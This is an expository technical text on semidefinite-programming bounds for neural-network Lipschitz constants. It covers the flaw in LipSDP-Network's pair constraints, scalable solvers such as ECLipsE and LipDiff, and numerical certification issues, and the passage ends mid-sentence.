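LipSDP-Network, the third variant of LipSDP, has a weight for each neuron and each pair of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues presented it in 2019 as the most accurate variant, but its pair constraints do not hold in general, so its bounds can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The pair constraints were meant to use the fact that all hidden neurons in most networks apply the same activation function, which constraints on individual neurons ignore.

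### The claim

Write eᵢ for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Lemma 1 of the LipSDP paper allows multipliers of the form

T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with all λᵢᵢ, λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The first sum is the diagonal part. For slopes in [0, 1], each term of the second sum amounts to the claim that

(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)) ≥ 0,

where Δz and Δy are again the changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs between two network inputs.

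A very similar inequality is true. At a single network input, neurons i and j produce the points (zᵢ, yᵢ) and (zⱼ, yⱼ), which both lie on the graph of φ. The chord between them therefore has a slope between 0 and 1, and so

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Lemma 1 is the same claim about changes instead of values. Replacing values with changes is valid for a single neuron but not for two. For a single neuron, a function φ with slopes in [0, 1] satisfies y(z − y) ≥ 0 when φ(0) = 0, and it satisfies Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0 whether or not φ(0) = 0.

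### Counterexamples

The network f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) is enough to show this. Both neurons have Δz = Δx, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0 and the claimed inequality becomes

−(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0.

Since Δf = Δy₁ − Δy₂, this would mean that f never changes. But when x moves from −1 to 1, Δy = (2, 0) and the left-hand side is −4.

LipSDP-Network wrongly certifies that f is constant. The matrix T = ½(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Then TW⁰ = 0 because the two incoming weights are equal, and 2T = W¹ᵀW¹. The only nonzero entry of M(ρ, T) is therefore −ρ, in the top left corner. The matrix inequality holds for every ρ > 0, however small, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

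Pauli and colleagues published the first counterexample of this kind in 2020, with tanh neurons:

h(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

They chose it because it resembles the cosine function, differing by at most 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2. The steepest slope of h is about 0.93. Their network also has equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ makes the matrix inequality feasible for every positive ρ.

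They also violated Lemma 1 directly, without building a network. For two ReLUs, let the input vectors be (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0). The inputs then differ by (1.5, 1) and the outputs by (0, 1), so with the same T the quadratic form is

2 · (1.5 − 1) · (0 − 1) − 2 · (0 − 1)² = −3.

Pauli and colleagues print −2, which is the value at (−1, 0) rather than (−1.5, 0). The slip doesn't affect the argument, since Lemma 1 requires the form to be nonnegative.

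Another way to see the problem is that M(ρ, T) does not contain the biases, so it is the same matrix for the small network and for the version with two equal biases. Unlike the original, that version is constant. Any T that proves it constant would also prove the original constant.

### The faulty step

The proof of Lemma 1 begins with a correct result about single inputs. If φ(0) = 0 and every neuron applies φ, the constraint holds for (z, y) with any T of the form above. The diagonal terms compare each neuron's point with the origin, which lies on the graph of φ because φ(0) = 0. The other terms compare the points of two neurons.

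To get from values to changes, Fazlyab and colleagues shift the activation function. For a fixed starting point z, they define

φ̃(z, δ) = φ(z + δ) − φ(z).

As a function of δ, φ̃(z, δ) has the same slope interval as φ and is zero at δ = 0. The argument then applies the single-input result to the vector with entries φ̃(z₁, δ₁), …, φ̃(zₙ, δₙ). But that result requires all entries to come from one function, and neurons with different starting points zᵢ have different shifted functions.

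In the small network with starting point x = −1, the neurons' inputs are 0 and −2. The shifted functions are max(δ, 0) for the first neuron and max(δ − 2, 0) for the second. At δ = 2 they give the points (2, 2) and (2, 0), which lie on a vertical line. Each shifted function has slopes in [0, 1], but a line from one graph to the other can have any slope.

The diagonal terms remain valid because each one uses only a single neuron's shifted function and the origin, which lies on every shifted graph.

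### Coupling neurons at a single input

DeepSDP, which bounds outputs, uses the inequality for values, so its pair constraints are valid. For the small network, z₁ − z₂ = (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2 and y₁ − y₂ = f, and the pair constraint reads

f(f − 2) ≤ 0.

It confines f to the interval [0, 2], which is the exact output range over all inputs. For the matrix inequality, give the pair the weight 1/2. With the factors of 2 in DeepSDP's matrices, the pair contributes f(2 − f) and the claim f ≤ 2 contributes 2(f − 2). They add up to

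f(2 − f) + 2(f − 2) = −(f − 2)²,

which is never positive. The certificate contains no term for the input set, so the bound holds for every x. With the same weight, the claim f ≥ 0 gives −f², so the lower bound follows as well.

Constraints on the individual neurons can prove only f ≤ 2.32 on [−2, 2]. They give no finite bound over all inputs, because the random mixture behind the 2.32 bound can spread without limit as the interval widens. The pair constraint rules out that mixture.

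The two uses of coupling differ because of the biases. The single-input constraint f(f − 2) ≤ 0 depends on the biases through z₁ − z₂ = 2. Taking differences between two inputs cancels them, so the constraint becomes (Δf)² ≤ 0, which is false.

When interval arithmetic shows that two ReLUs are both always on, the chord between their points has slope 1, and when it shows that both are always off, the slope is 0. In either case the pair constraint becomes an equation, so its weight may have either sign.

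How much coupling helps depends on which neurons it connects. In the DeepSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues report that removing the coupling between neurons of the same layer did not loosen any bound in their experiments, whereas coupling across layers was very effective. They enclosed the outputs of random networks in six-sided polygons, using networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer. Coupling made the polygons smaller, especially for deep networks. The small network shows that coupling within a layer can also matter, so their observation about single layers does not always hold.

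A network with 500 hidden neurons has 124,750 pairs, so coupling them all soon requires too much computation. Fazlyab and colleagues found that most pairs were redundant, but they had no method for predicting which ones would help.

For ReLU, the pair constraint follows from simpler facts. Let p = y − z, which is never negative and is zero whenever y is positive. Then yᵢpᵢ = yⱼpⱼ = 0, and expanding the product gives

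(yᵢ − yⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) = yᵢpⱼ + yⱼpᵢ.

Both terms on the right are products of nonnegative numbers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove more generally that once a program includes all such products, each with its own weight, slope constraints between pairs of ReLUs are redundant. The argument fails for changes because Δy and Δp can be negative.

### What falls and what stands

LipSDP-Network does not guarantee an upper bound on L, because nonzero pair weights let the solver rely on a false inequality. Its result is never larger than the LipSDP-Neuron bound, since setting all pair weights to zero is allowed, and it may still happen to be above L.

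The evidence that the program with all pair weights is nearly exact also fails. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds almost coincide with ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖, which they used as a naive lower bound. This norm can exceed the true constant of a ReLU network, so closeness to it was already weak evidence. The false constraints can also pull the result down towards the norm, though never below it, because the identity function satisfies the pair constraints too. In the small network, the result falls to zero because W¹W⁰ = 0.

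LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because both use a diagonal T. The 2019 comparison on MNIST classifiers and the timings for large networks used only these two variants. Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP-Network on a random network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, coupling randomly chosen pairs. The computation time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons, and they judged the method intractable for even modestly large networks, so the error probably had little practical effect.

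Most later work adopts the restriction to diagonal T, including Fazlyab's own 2023 paper with Entesari and colleagues. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) also gives the incremental constraint only for diagonal multipliers.

The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues correctly defines the set of permitted T as the diagonal matrices, but credits this set to Lemma 1 of the LipSDP paper, which gives a larger, invalid set. It mentions neither the pair terms in that lemma nor the counterexample, although one of its stated aims is to supply results that are missing or incorrect in the literature.

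### Valid constraints on changes

ReLUs satisfy incremental quadratic constraints beyond those given by diagonal multipliers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found examples in which these other constraints gave better Lipschitz bounds, after initially conjecturing that there might be no others.

They derived the complete set by treating n ReLUs at two inputs as 2n ReLUs at one input. A quadratic form in the changes Δz and Δy is also a quadratic form in the 2n inputs and 2n outputs, so their copositivity test for ordinary constraints applies. The test involves 2²ⁿ = 4ⁿ on/off patterns and 2n-by-2n matrices.

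Even with the complete set, sharing an activation function across neurons gives no advantage. A single ReLU can produce every pair (Δz, Δy) with a slope between 0 and 1. An incremental constraint must hold for all vectors of neuron inputs, so each neuron's pair can be chosen independently of the others. Any incremental quadratic constraint that holds for n ReLUs therefore also holds for n different functions with slopes in [0, 1]. No other choice of quadratic form in the changes can make the idea behind Lemma 1 work.

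The complete set therefore cannot give a Lipschitz bound below the formal constant, the largest constant obtainable by giving each neuron any slope in [0, 1]. It can remove the extra slack from the S-procedure, and it removes all of that slack for one hidden layer with an invertible W⁰. In that case Δx = (W⁰)⁻¹Δz, so the left side of the desired inequality ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0 is a quadratic form in Δz and Δy. If √ρ is at least the formal constant, this form is nonnegative for all permitted changes, so it belongs to the complete set.

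Since 4ⁿ conditions are manageable only for very small n, Vahedi Noori and colleagues also propose a cheaper family with one inequality per pair of neurons:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If Δz₁ and Δz₂ have the same sign, so do Δy₁ and Δy₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, Δy₁Δy₂ may be negative, but it is at least Δz₁Δz₂ because each output changes by no more than its input. The left-hand side is then at least (Δz₁)² + (Δz₂)². The proof uses only each neuron's own slope interval, so it holds even when the neurons have different starting points. However, it treats the two sign cases separately, which the S-procedure cannot do when it adds up the individual slope constraints. The inequality can therefore give the solver information that those sums do not.

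The three sets of constraints were compared on a ReLU network with three inputs, two hidden layers (the first with two neurons, the second with one), and two outputs.

| Incremental constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal multipliers | 1.2528 | 0.3 |
| Diagonal multipliers and the pair inequality | 1.2528 | 0.3 |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set gives the true constant to four decimal places. The bound from diagonal multipliers is 6% too large, and the norm product, about 2.53, is more than twice the true value.

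The printed weights let us check where the 6% comes from. With the second-layer neuron on, the three patterns in which at least one first-layer neuron is on give gradients of norm 1.1804, 1.1815 and 1.1817. The formal constant is therefore also 1.1817, and all the slack in the diagonal bound comes from the S-procedure, which has to cover three almost equally steep patterns with a single set of multipliers.

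The pair inequality made no difference here, and the paper contains no example in which it tightens a Lipschitz bound. It also does not help with the network of three unit vectors at 120°, where the best bound stays at √(9/8).

The complete set required 64 copositivity conditions for the three neurons in this example and would require more than a million for ten. Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe the example as academic and leave larger networks to future work.

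## Solving the matrix inequality for large networks

LipSDP is hard for standard solvers once its matrix has a few thousand rows, one for each input and hidden neuron. Some methods find the same optimum with less computation. Others use a multiplier T that is quick to compute, which gives a valid but looser bound.

### Why the plain program stalls

Most semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, which take a few dozen steps towards the optimum and solve a dense system of linear equations at each step. For a matrix with A rows and B unknowns, Xu and Sivaranjani put the computation on the order of A³ + A²B² operations. LipSDP-Neuron has about as many unknowns as rows, so n hidden layers of m neurons require on the order of n⁴m⁴ operations. On their laptop, the time rose from 89 seconds for 10 layers of 100 neurons to 789 seconds for 20 layers.

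Memory can run out even sooner. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, tried LipSDP on a convolutional network whose matrix has 4,021 rows, and the solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB. The way the modelling software passes the problem to the solver probably matters as well as the network's size, since Fazlyab and colleagues handled 3,000 hidden neurons with 16 GB in 2019.

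### Splitting the matrix along its band

Because the LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, we can split the large inequality into smaller ones. For two hidden layers with slopes in [0, 1], there are two, which share a new unknown, the symmetric matrix X:

```
[ ρI       −W⁰ᵀT₁ ]
[ −T₁W⁰     X     ]  ⪰ 0

[ 2T₁ − X   −W¹ᵀT₂       ]
[ −T₂W¹     2T₂ − W²ᵀW²  ]  ⪰ 0
```

The two small inequalities hold for some X exactly when the large one holds. If we pad both small matrices with zeros and add them, X cancels and the sum is the negative of the full LipSDP matrix, so the small inequalities imply the large one. Conversely, if the large one holds, then X = T₁W⁰W⁰ᵀT₁/ρ satisfies both small ones, because it is the smallest X that the first allows and it turns the second into the Schur complement of the full matrix.

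In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) derived this split from a general theorem about sparse matrices. A matrix's sparsity pattern can be represented by a graph with one vertex per row and an edge wherever an entry may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge that cuts across it. A matrix whose graph is chordal is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite pieces, one for each maximal group of vertices that are all joined to each other. In LipSDP, each group consists of two neighbouring layers.

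The largest network used to test Chordal-LipSDP had 50 layers, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer and two inputs. The method replaces this network's 2,452-row matrix with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each. The bound is the same, and the time saved is greatest for networks deeper than about 20 layers. But the method adds unknowns. A symmetric matrix X for a layer of 100 neurons has 5,050 of them, so wide layers remain a problem.

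Xue and colleagues also included a parameter τ that couples each neuron to its τ nearest neighbours, and reported tighter bounds as τ grows. These are the invalid couplings from LipSDP-Network. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and state that in general only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. Xu and Sivaranjani left Chordal-LipSDP out of their comparison for this reason, although with τ = 0 it would have been the natural method to compare with theirs.

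### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Wang and colleagues kept the matrix whole and changed the solver. Their reformulation, EP-LipSDP, moves the matrix inequality into the objective as a penalty, so that gradient-based methods like those used to train neural networks can minimize it. For one hidden layer and a single output, it uses the matrix C:

```
[ Σaᵢsᵢ + γ − ζ    0       W¹      ]
[ 0               −γI      W⁰ᵀT    ]
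[ W¹ᵀ              TW⁰    −2T − S  ]
```

Here S is a diagonal matrix with entries sᵢ ≥ 0, and aᵢ is the squared length of the i-th row of W⁰. If C ⪯ 0, then ζ/2 is a Lipschitz bound. For an input change of length 1, multiplying C on both sides by the vector (1, Δx, Δy) gives a sum that is at most 0. The terms in γ cancel, the terms in T are nonnegative by the slope constraints, and the terms in S are nonnegative because neuron i's output can change by at most √aᵢ, so 2Δf ≤ ζ. The bound for longer and shorter changes follows by rescaling.

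The terms in S add no information about the network, but they make it possible to repair a violated constraint at a known cost. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of C is λ > 0. Raise γ and every sᵢ by λ, and raise ζ by (2 + Σaᵢ)λ. Every diagonal entry of C falls by exactly λ, so the new matrix has no positive eigenvalue. EP-LipSDP therefore minimizes

ζ + (2 + Σaᵢ) · max(0, λ),

where the penalty equals the cost of the repair. The minimum is the same as that of LipSDP, and half the objective is a valid Lipschitz bound at every step along the way. A user can stop at any time.

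Each step needs only the largest eigenvalue of C and that eigenvalue's gradient. The implementation, LipDiff, runs on graphics processors and estimates the eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which multiplies vectors by C and can skip the zeros in C. LipDiff starts from the weights that reproduce the norm product, so it can only improve on that bound.

On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, LipDiff bounded the Lipschitz constant of one class score at 4.90, compared with 4.82 for LipSDP and 9.31 for the norm product. (Wang and colleagues report 128 neurons in the layer, but their parameter count and matrix size both correspond to 256.) The gap of 0.08 between LipDiff and LipSDP comes from stopping early. On a CIFAR-10 network with a 22,529-row matrix, LipDiff gave a bound of 14.8, compared with 35.5 for the norm product, and used 60 GB of memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory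 use as growing roughly linearly with the size of the constraint. In their figures, it grows about linearly with the number of matrix entries, and therefore quadratically with the number of rows.

They also applied LipDiff to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet, and obtained a bound 73% below the norm product. But they had to split AlexNet into parts and multiply the parts' bounds, so this bound isn't the LipSDP optimum for the whole network.

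Others have had less success with LipDiff on deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani report bounds of 1.7 times the norm product for a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons, and more than two million times for one with 50 layers of 40. A run that starts at the norm product and keeps its best value can't end above it, so they may have started from random weights. Random starts gave Wang and colleagues a bound of 2,202 on a network whose norm product is 24.8. A poor start does more harm in deeper networks, because the penalty factor then contains products of squared spectral norms and can become very large.

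### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, passes through the network once and fixes the multiplier of each layer before moving to the next. To set it up, divide the LipSDP inequality by ρ and let Tₖ stand for the old multiplier divided by ρ. The unknown ρ then appears only in the last block. Starting from M₀ = I, compute for each hidden layer k = 1, …, ℓ

Fₖ = Wᵏ⁻¹ Mₖ₋₁⁻¹ (Wᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ and Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖFₖTₖ.

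This is a Cholesky factorization carried out block by block, with each Mₖ the Schur complement of everything before it. The large inequality holds strictly exactly when M₁, …, Mₗ₋₁ and Mₗ − WˡᵀWˡ/ρ are all positive definite (writing the subscript l for ℓ). Once the multipliers are fixed, the best bound is

ρ = the largest eigenvalue of Wˡ Mₗ⁻¹ Wˡᵀ.

If the network's input changes by Δx, the change Δy in the outputs of layer k satisfies ΔyᵀMₖΔy ≤ ‖Δx‖². Mₖ therefore describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible Δy for a given ‖Δx‖, whereas the norm product bounds only the length of Δy.

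Up to this point nothing is lost. The loss comes from choosing the multipliers in order. ECLipsE picks the diagonal Tₖ that maximizes c subject to

2Tₖ − TₖFₖTₖ − c WᵏᵀWᵏ ≻ 0,

which a Schur complement turns into a small semidefinite program the size of one layer. The value 1/c is the squared Lipschitz bound for the network cut off just after Wᵏ. ECLipsE thus makes the bound as small as possible at each cut, which need not be best for the layers still to come.

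With one hidden layer there are no later layers, so ECLipsE solves LipSDP-Neuron exactly. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the two methods' bounds agree to three decimals on all five networks with one hidden layer. On the deeper networks that LipSDP-Neuron could also handle, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% larger. Its running time grows as nm⁴, linearly in the depth n but still steeply in the width m. With 50 layers, it exceeded 30 minutes once the layers had 300 neurons.

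ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It sets

Tₖ = I/σₖ, where σₖ is the largest eigenvalue of Fₖ.

This makes the smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ as large as possible with a single weight per layer, but ignores the next weight matrix. The number of operations falls to the order of nm³, and computing the bound for a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons took 16 seconds.

For the network f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0), F₁ = W⁰W⁰ᵀ is the 2-by-2 matrix of ones. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, so ECLipsE-Fast sets T₁ = I/2. Then M₁ has rows (3/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 3/4), with eigenvalue 1/2 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The output row W¹ = (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and has squared length 2, so ρ = 2/1 = 2. The resulting bound is √2, which is between the true Lipschitz constant, 1, and the norm product, 2.

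ECLipsE leaves t free in T₁ = tI. The eigenvalues of M₁ are then 2t − 2t² and 2t, and ρ = 2/(2t) = 1/t. The first eigenvalue is positive as long as t < 1, so ECLipsE moves t towards 1, which brings the bound closer to the true value.

The differences accumulate over a second step. Feeding f into itself gives a network with two hidden layers and a middle weight matrix with two equal rows (1, −1). The true constant of f(f(x)) is still 1. The first step of ECLipsE-Fast is unchanged. In the second, F₂ has all four entries equal to 2 and largest eigenvalue 4, so T₂ = I/4. M₂ has eigenvalue 1/2 along (1, −1), which gives ρ = 2/(1/2) = 4 and a bound of 2. The norm product is √2 · 2 · √2 = 4, and ECLipsE again approaches 1.

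In this example, ECLipsE-Fast improves on the norm product by a factor of √2 at each hidden layer, which is the most it can gain on any network. The eigenvalues of its Mₖ always lie between 1/σₖ and 2/σₖ. The lower limit ensures that the bound never exceeds the norm product, and the upper limit caps the improvement.

The CPLip column in Xu and Sivaranjani's results needs correcting. They describe CPLip, the method of Combettes and Pesquet, as the most accurate on smaller networks, with values about half those of LipSDP-Layer. But for one hidden layer, CPLip can't be less than half the norm product. For the narrowest network, half the norm product is 0.510, but the table lists 0.469. A missing factor of 2 would explain the whole column.

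### Other multipliers in closed form

Syed and Hu observed that the recursion doesn't depend on where the multipliers come from. Any positive diagonal Tₖ for which Mₖ is positive definite leads to a valid bound, and this condition is equivalent to

Tₖ⁻¹ ≻ Fₖ/2.

The task is therefore to find a diagonal matrix that exceeds a known matrix, and there are several quick ways to do so:

- ECLipsE-SN uses Tₖ = (c/σₖ)I for any c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1.
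- ECLipsE-GC divides c by the sum of the absolute values in each row of Fₖ, which gives each neuron its own weight without any eigenvalue computation.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns before taking these sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift deals with the diagonal of Fₖ separately and applies an eigenvalue bound only to the rest.

For the small network, ECLipsE-SN gives ρ = 2/c, so its bound approaches 1 as c approaches 2. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is loose there only because it uses c = 1. Separate weights for the neurons matter more in the rescaled version, 0.1 · max(10x + 10, 0) − max(x − 1, 0). ECLipsE-Fast gives 7.14 for this network, and ECLipsE-SN approaches LipSDP-Layer's bound of 5.05 as c approaches 2. The row sums of F₁ are 110 and 11, so ECLipsE-GC gives the first neuron a tenth of the second one's weight, and its bound approaches 1.74. The ideal ratio is a hundredth, which would give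 a bound of 1.

Syed and Hu suggest the diagonal entries of Fₖ as natural scaling factors for ECLipsE-GCS. In this example, these factors shift the weights the wrong way, and the bound stays above 15.8, which is worse than the norm product of 10.1.

Syed and Hu recommend computing all of these bounds for several values of c and keeping the smallest, which is valid because they all are. On an MNIST classifier with 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Shift lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound from 18.8 to 17.3. On a random network with 100 layers, ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bound, 67.6 compared with 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast, and ECLipsE-GCS gave the largest, 91.3. The best c also varied, since setting it to 1.3 tightened the bounds on the MNIST networks but loosened them on the deep random ones.

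### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The equivalent weight matrix is huge because even a layer with 32 channels on a 14-by-14 image has 6,272 outputs. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) avoid writing out this matrix by treating the layer number as time, as the DeepSDP paper does.

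They attach a matrix Xₖ to the output of each layer and require

ΔuᵀXₖ₋₁Δu ≥ ΔyᵀXₖΔy

for every change Δu in the layer's input and the resulting change Δy in its output. With X₀ = ρI at the start and the identity at the end, chaining these inequalities gives ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². Each type of layer contributes its own small matrix inequality, and the solver chooses all the Xₖ together. For fully connected networks this is the chordal split again, and Pauli and colleagues prove that it has the same optimum as LipSDP.

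For a convolution, one method treats the row and column positions in the image as two further time axes. The filter's memory holds the values it still needs from nearby rows and columns. The size of the matrix inequality then depends on the number of channels and the filter size, but not on the image size. With 32 input channels, 32 output channels and a 3-by-3 filter, the matrix has 192 rows, including those for the activation functions.

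This saving can loosen the bound because the same Xₖ must be used at every position, the two image axes need separate memory terms, and the analysis covers an infinite image instead of a finite one. Average and maximum pooling both enter through their Lipschitz constants, and maximum pooling also forces Xₖ to be diagonal. A skip connection adds one block to the matrix, linking the layer's input directly to its final activation functions.

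Keeping the skip connection inside the inequality gave a tighter bound for an 18-layer fully connected residual network. The new method's joint bound was 7,265, while bounding each residual path separately with LipSDP, adding 1 for the skip connection and multiplying the results gave 127,800. On a convolutional residual network, the separate approach gave the tighter bound, 9.8 × 10⁷ compared with 3.6 × 10⁸ for the new method, but took 21.5 hours instead of 98 seconds. Neither convolutional bound is of much use for certification, since with L = 3.6 × 10⁸ the certified radius is about two billionths of the margin.

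Standard dot-product attention in transformers has no global Lipschitz constant, so no choice of T can give a finite ρ. For example, with two tokens represented by the numbers x₁ and x₂, and all query, key and value weights equal to 1, the first output is an average of x₁ and x₂ in the proportions exp(x₁²) to exp(x₁x₂). At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = a, its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + a²/4, which grows without limit as a increases. Certifying a transformer therefore requires restricting the inputs or changing the attention mechanism.

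### Sizes, times and bounds

The table lists results for the main methods. The times come from different machines, so only those from the same source are comparable. Layer counts for the random networks include the output layer. "GLipSDP" is the layer-by-layer method of Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer.

| Network | Method | Bound | Norm product | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer (1,041 rows) | LipSDP | 4.82 | 9.31 | 55 s | Wang and colleagues |
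| Same | LipDiff | 4.90 | 9.31 | 29 s | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (22,529 rows) | LipDiff | 14.8 | 35.5 | 46 min | Wang and colleagues |
| Random, 20 layers × 100 | LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 | 0.346 | 789 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Same | ECLipsE | 0.276 | 0.346 | 36 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Same | ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 0.346 | 0.07 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 100 layers × 100 | ECLipsE | 57.7 | 95.3 | 189 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
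| Same | ECLipsE-Fast | 74.6 | 95.3 | 0.19 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | GLipSDP | 202 | 424 | 126 s | Pauli and colleagues |
| MNIST, 18-layer residual, fully connected | GLipSDP | 7,265 | 443,500 | 59 s | Pauli and colleagues |

At 100 layers, even ECLipsE's bound is only 39% below the norm product. The true Lipschitz constants of these random networks are unknown, so we can't tell whether the bound is still far above them.

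*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* also compares these methods. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour, but the closed-form methods still worked. At 100 layers, all of them ran, and the small-gain method's bound on the feedback loop's gain was 7.35 with LipDiff, 7.67 with ECLipsE, 9.47 with ECLipsE-GC and 14.74 with ECLipsE-SN.

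### From a solver's answer to a proof

A solver stops when its answer is feasible to within a tolerance, which Xue and colleagues set at 10⁻⁶. The returned matrix may therefore have a slightly positive eigenvalue, which violates the theorem's condition, and such an answer does not strictly prove the bound.

In the scaled form used for ECLipsE, ρ appears only in the last block, so raising ρ repairs the certificate exactly when every Mₖ is positive definite. For the small network, suppose the solver returns t = 1.000001. The eigenvalue of M₁ along (1, 1) is then 2t − 2t², or about −0.000002, regardless of ρ. Multiplying t by 0.99999 makes the eigenvalue positive, and ρ = 1/t then certifies a bound of about 1.000005. Optimal multipliers often lie on the edge of the permitted region, so failures that raising ρ cannot repair are common.

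The same repair works at any depth. It goes through the layers in order and shrinks Tₖ whenever Mₖ is not positive definite. A small enough Tₖ always makes Mₖ positive definite, since the condition is Tₖ⁻¹ ≻ Fₖ/2. The repair then computes ρ from the last Mₗ instead of using the solver's value. If the solver returns a zero or negative weight for a neuron, that weight must be replaced with a positive one before the repair starts. A tiny replacement can greatly increase ρ, because Mₖ⁻¹ then has a very large entry.

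This kind of repair can't fix every failure. The repaired value of ρ may exceed a fixed threshold that an engineer needs it to stay below. In very deep networks, the entries of the Mₖ can differ by so many orders of magnitude that double-precision arithmetic can't determine the signs of the eigenvalues.

The final check must allow for rounding. One reliable test is to subtract a small multiple of the identity from the matrix and attempt a Cholesky factorization of the result. If the subtracted amount covers the accumulated rounding error and the factorization succeeds, the original matrix is positive definite. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the required amount is roughly 10⁻¹³ times the sum of the diagonal entries.

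Estimated eigenvalues need similar care, because power iteration and the Lanczos algorithm approach the largest eigenvalue from below. In the norm product, an underestimate at any layer makes the bound too small. In ECLipsE-Fast, a slightly low σₖ amounts to choosing c slightly above 1, which is still valid, so only the last eigenvalue needs a guaranteed upper bound, such as the largest row sum of absolute values. In LipDiff, the penalty factor multiplies any error in the eigenvalue, so Wang and colleagues also compute the eigenvalue exactly.

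There is also rounding in the network itself. The theorem concerns the function f in exact arithmetic, while a computer evaluates an approximation. If each computed score is within ε of its exact value throughout the region of interest, and the computed margin is m, then the computed class can't change within distance

(m − 4ε) / (√2 · L).

Rounding can change the margin by up to 2ε at the original input and another 2ε at the changed input, for a total of 4ε. For the earlier example with m = 2.5 and L = 5, ε = 0.001 shortens the radius by less than 0.2%. In low-precision arithmetic ε can be much larger, and a margin below 4ε does not certify any radius.

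A proof assistant could remove the need to trust the software that performs the check. It would have to confirm that the weights in T are nonnegative and that a matrix with rational entries is positive semidefinite, for example by writing its quadratic form as a sum of squares. The identity that proved L ≤ 1 for the small network has this form. For large networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation, because the fractions in an exact factorization gain digits at every step.

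## Bounds for part of the input space and for other norms

The global Lipschitz constant L is the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even if the function is flat on the inputs of interest. For example, the network f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) has L = 1 but a local constant of 0 on [2, 3].

Ignoring the biases makes global bounds looser still. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, constructed ReLU and tanh networks with one input, one output and d hidden neurons whose norm product grows in proportion to d. Changing only the biases moves the true constant anywhere from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to d. They also give a tiny example with two hidden layers,

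z = max(−1000 · max(1000x, 0), 0).

The second neuron never receives a positive input, so z is always 0. The norm product is a million, and LipSDP can't give a smaller bound because its constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1.

### One slope interval per neuron

If the network's input stays in a limited region, each neuron's input stays in some range [a, b]. The neuron's slope interval then only has to run from the smallest to the largest derivative on that range. This interval is [1, 1] for a ReLU that is always on in the region, [0, 0] for one that is always off, and still [0, 1] for one that can switch.

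The LipSDP condition needs only a small change. Put the lower slope limits of the neurons on the diagonal of a matrix D_α and the upper limits on the diagonal of D_β. For one hidden layer, the matrix M(ρ, T) becomes the one with block rows

(−2W⁰ᵀD_αD_βTW⁰ − ρI, W⁰ᵀ(D_α + D_β)T) and (T(D_α + D_β)W⁰, −2T + W¹ᵀW¹).

If the matrix has no positive eigenvalue for some diagonal T ≥ 0, √ρ bounds the local Lipschitz constant. The proof is the same as before, except that both inputs must come from the region. *Second-order Robustness* (2024) notes that Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab introduced a local version of LipSDP.

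On [2, 3], the small network's neurons receive inputs in [3, 4] and [1, 2]. Both are always on, so α = β = 1 for each. With T = I and ρ = 0, the quadratic form of the matrix is

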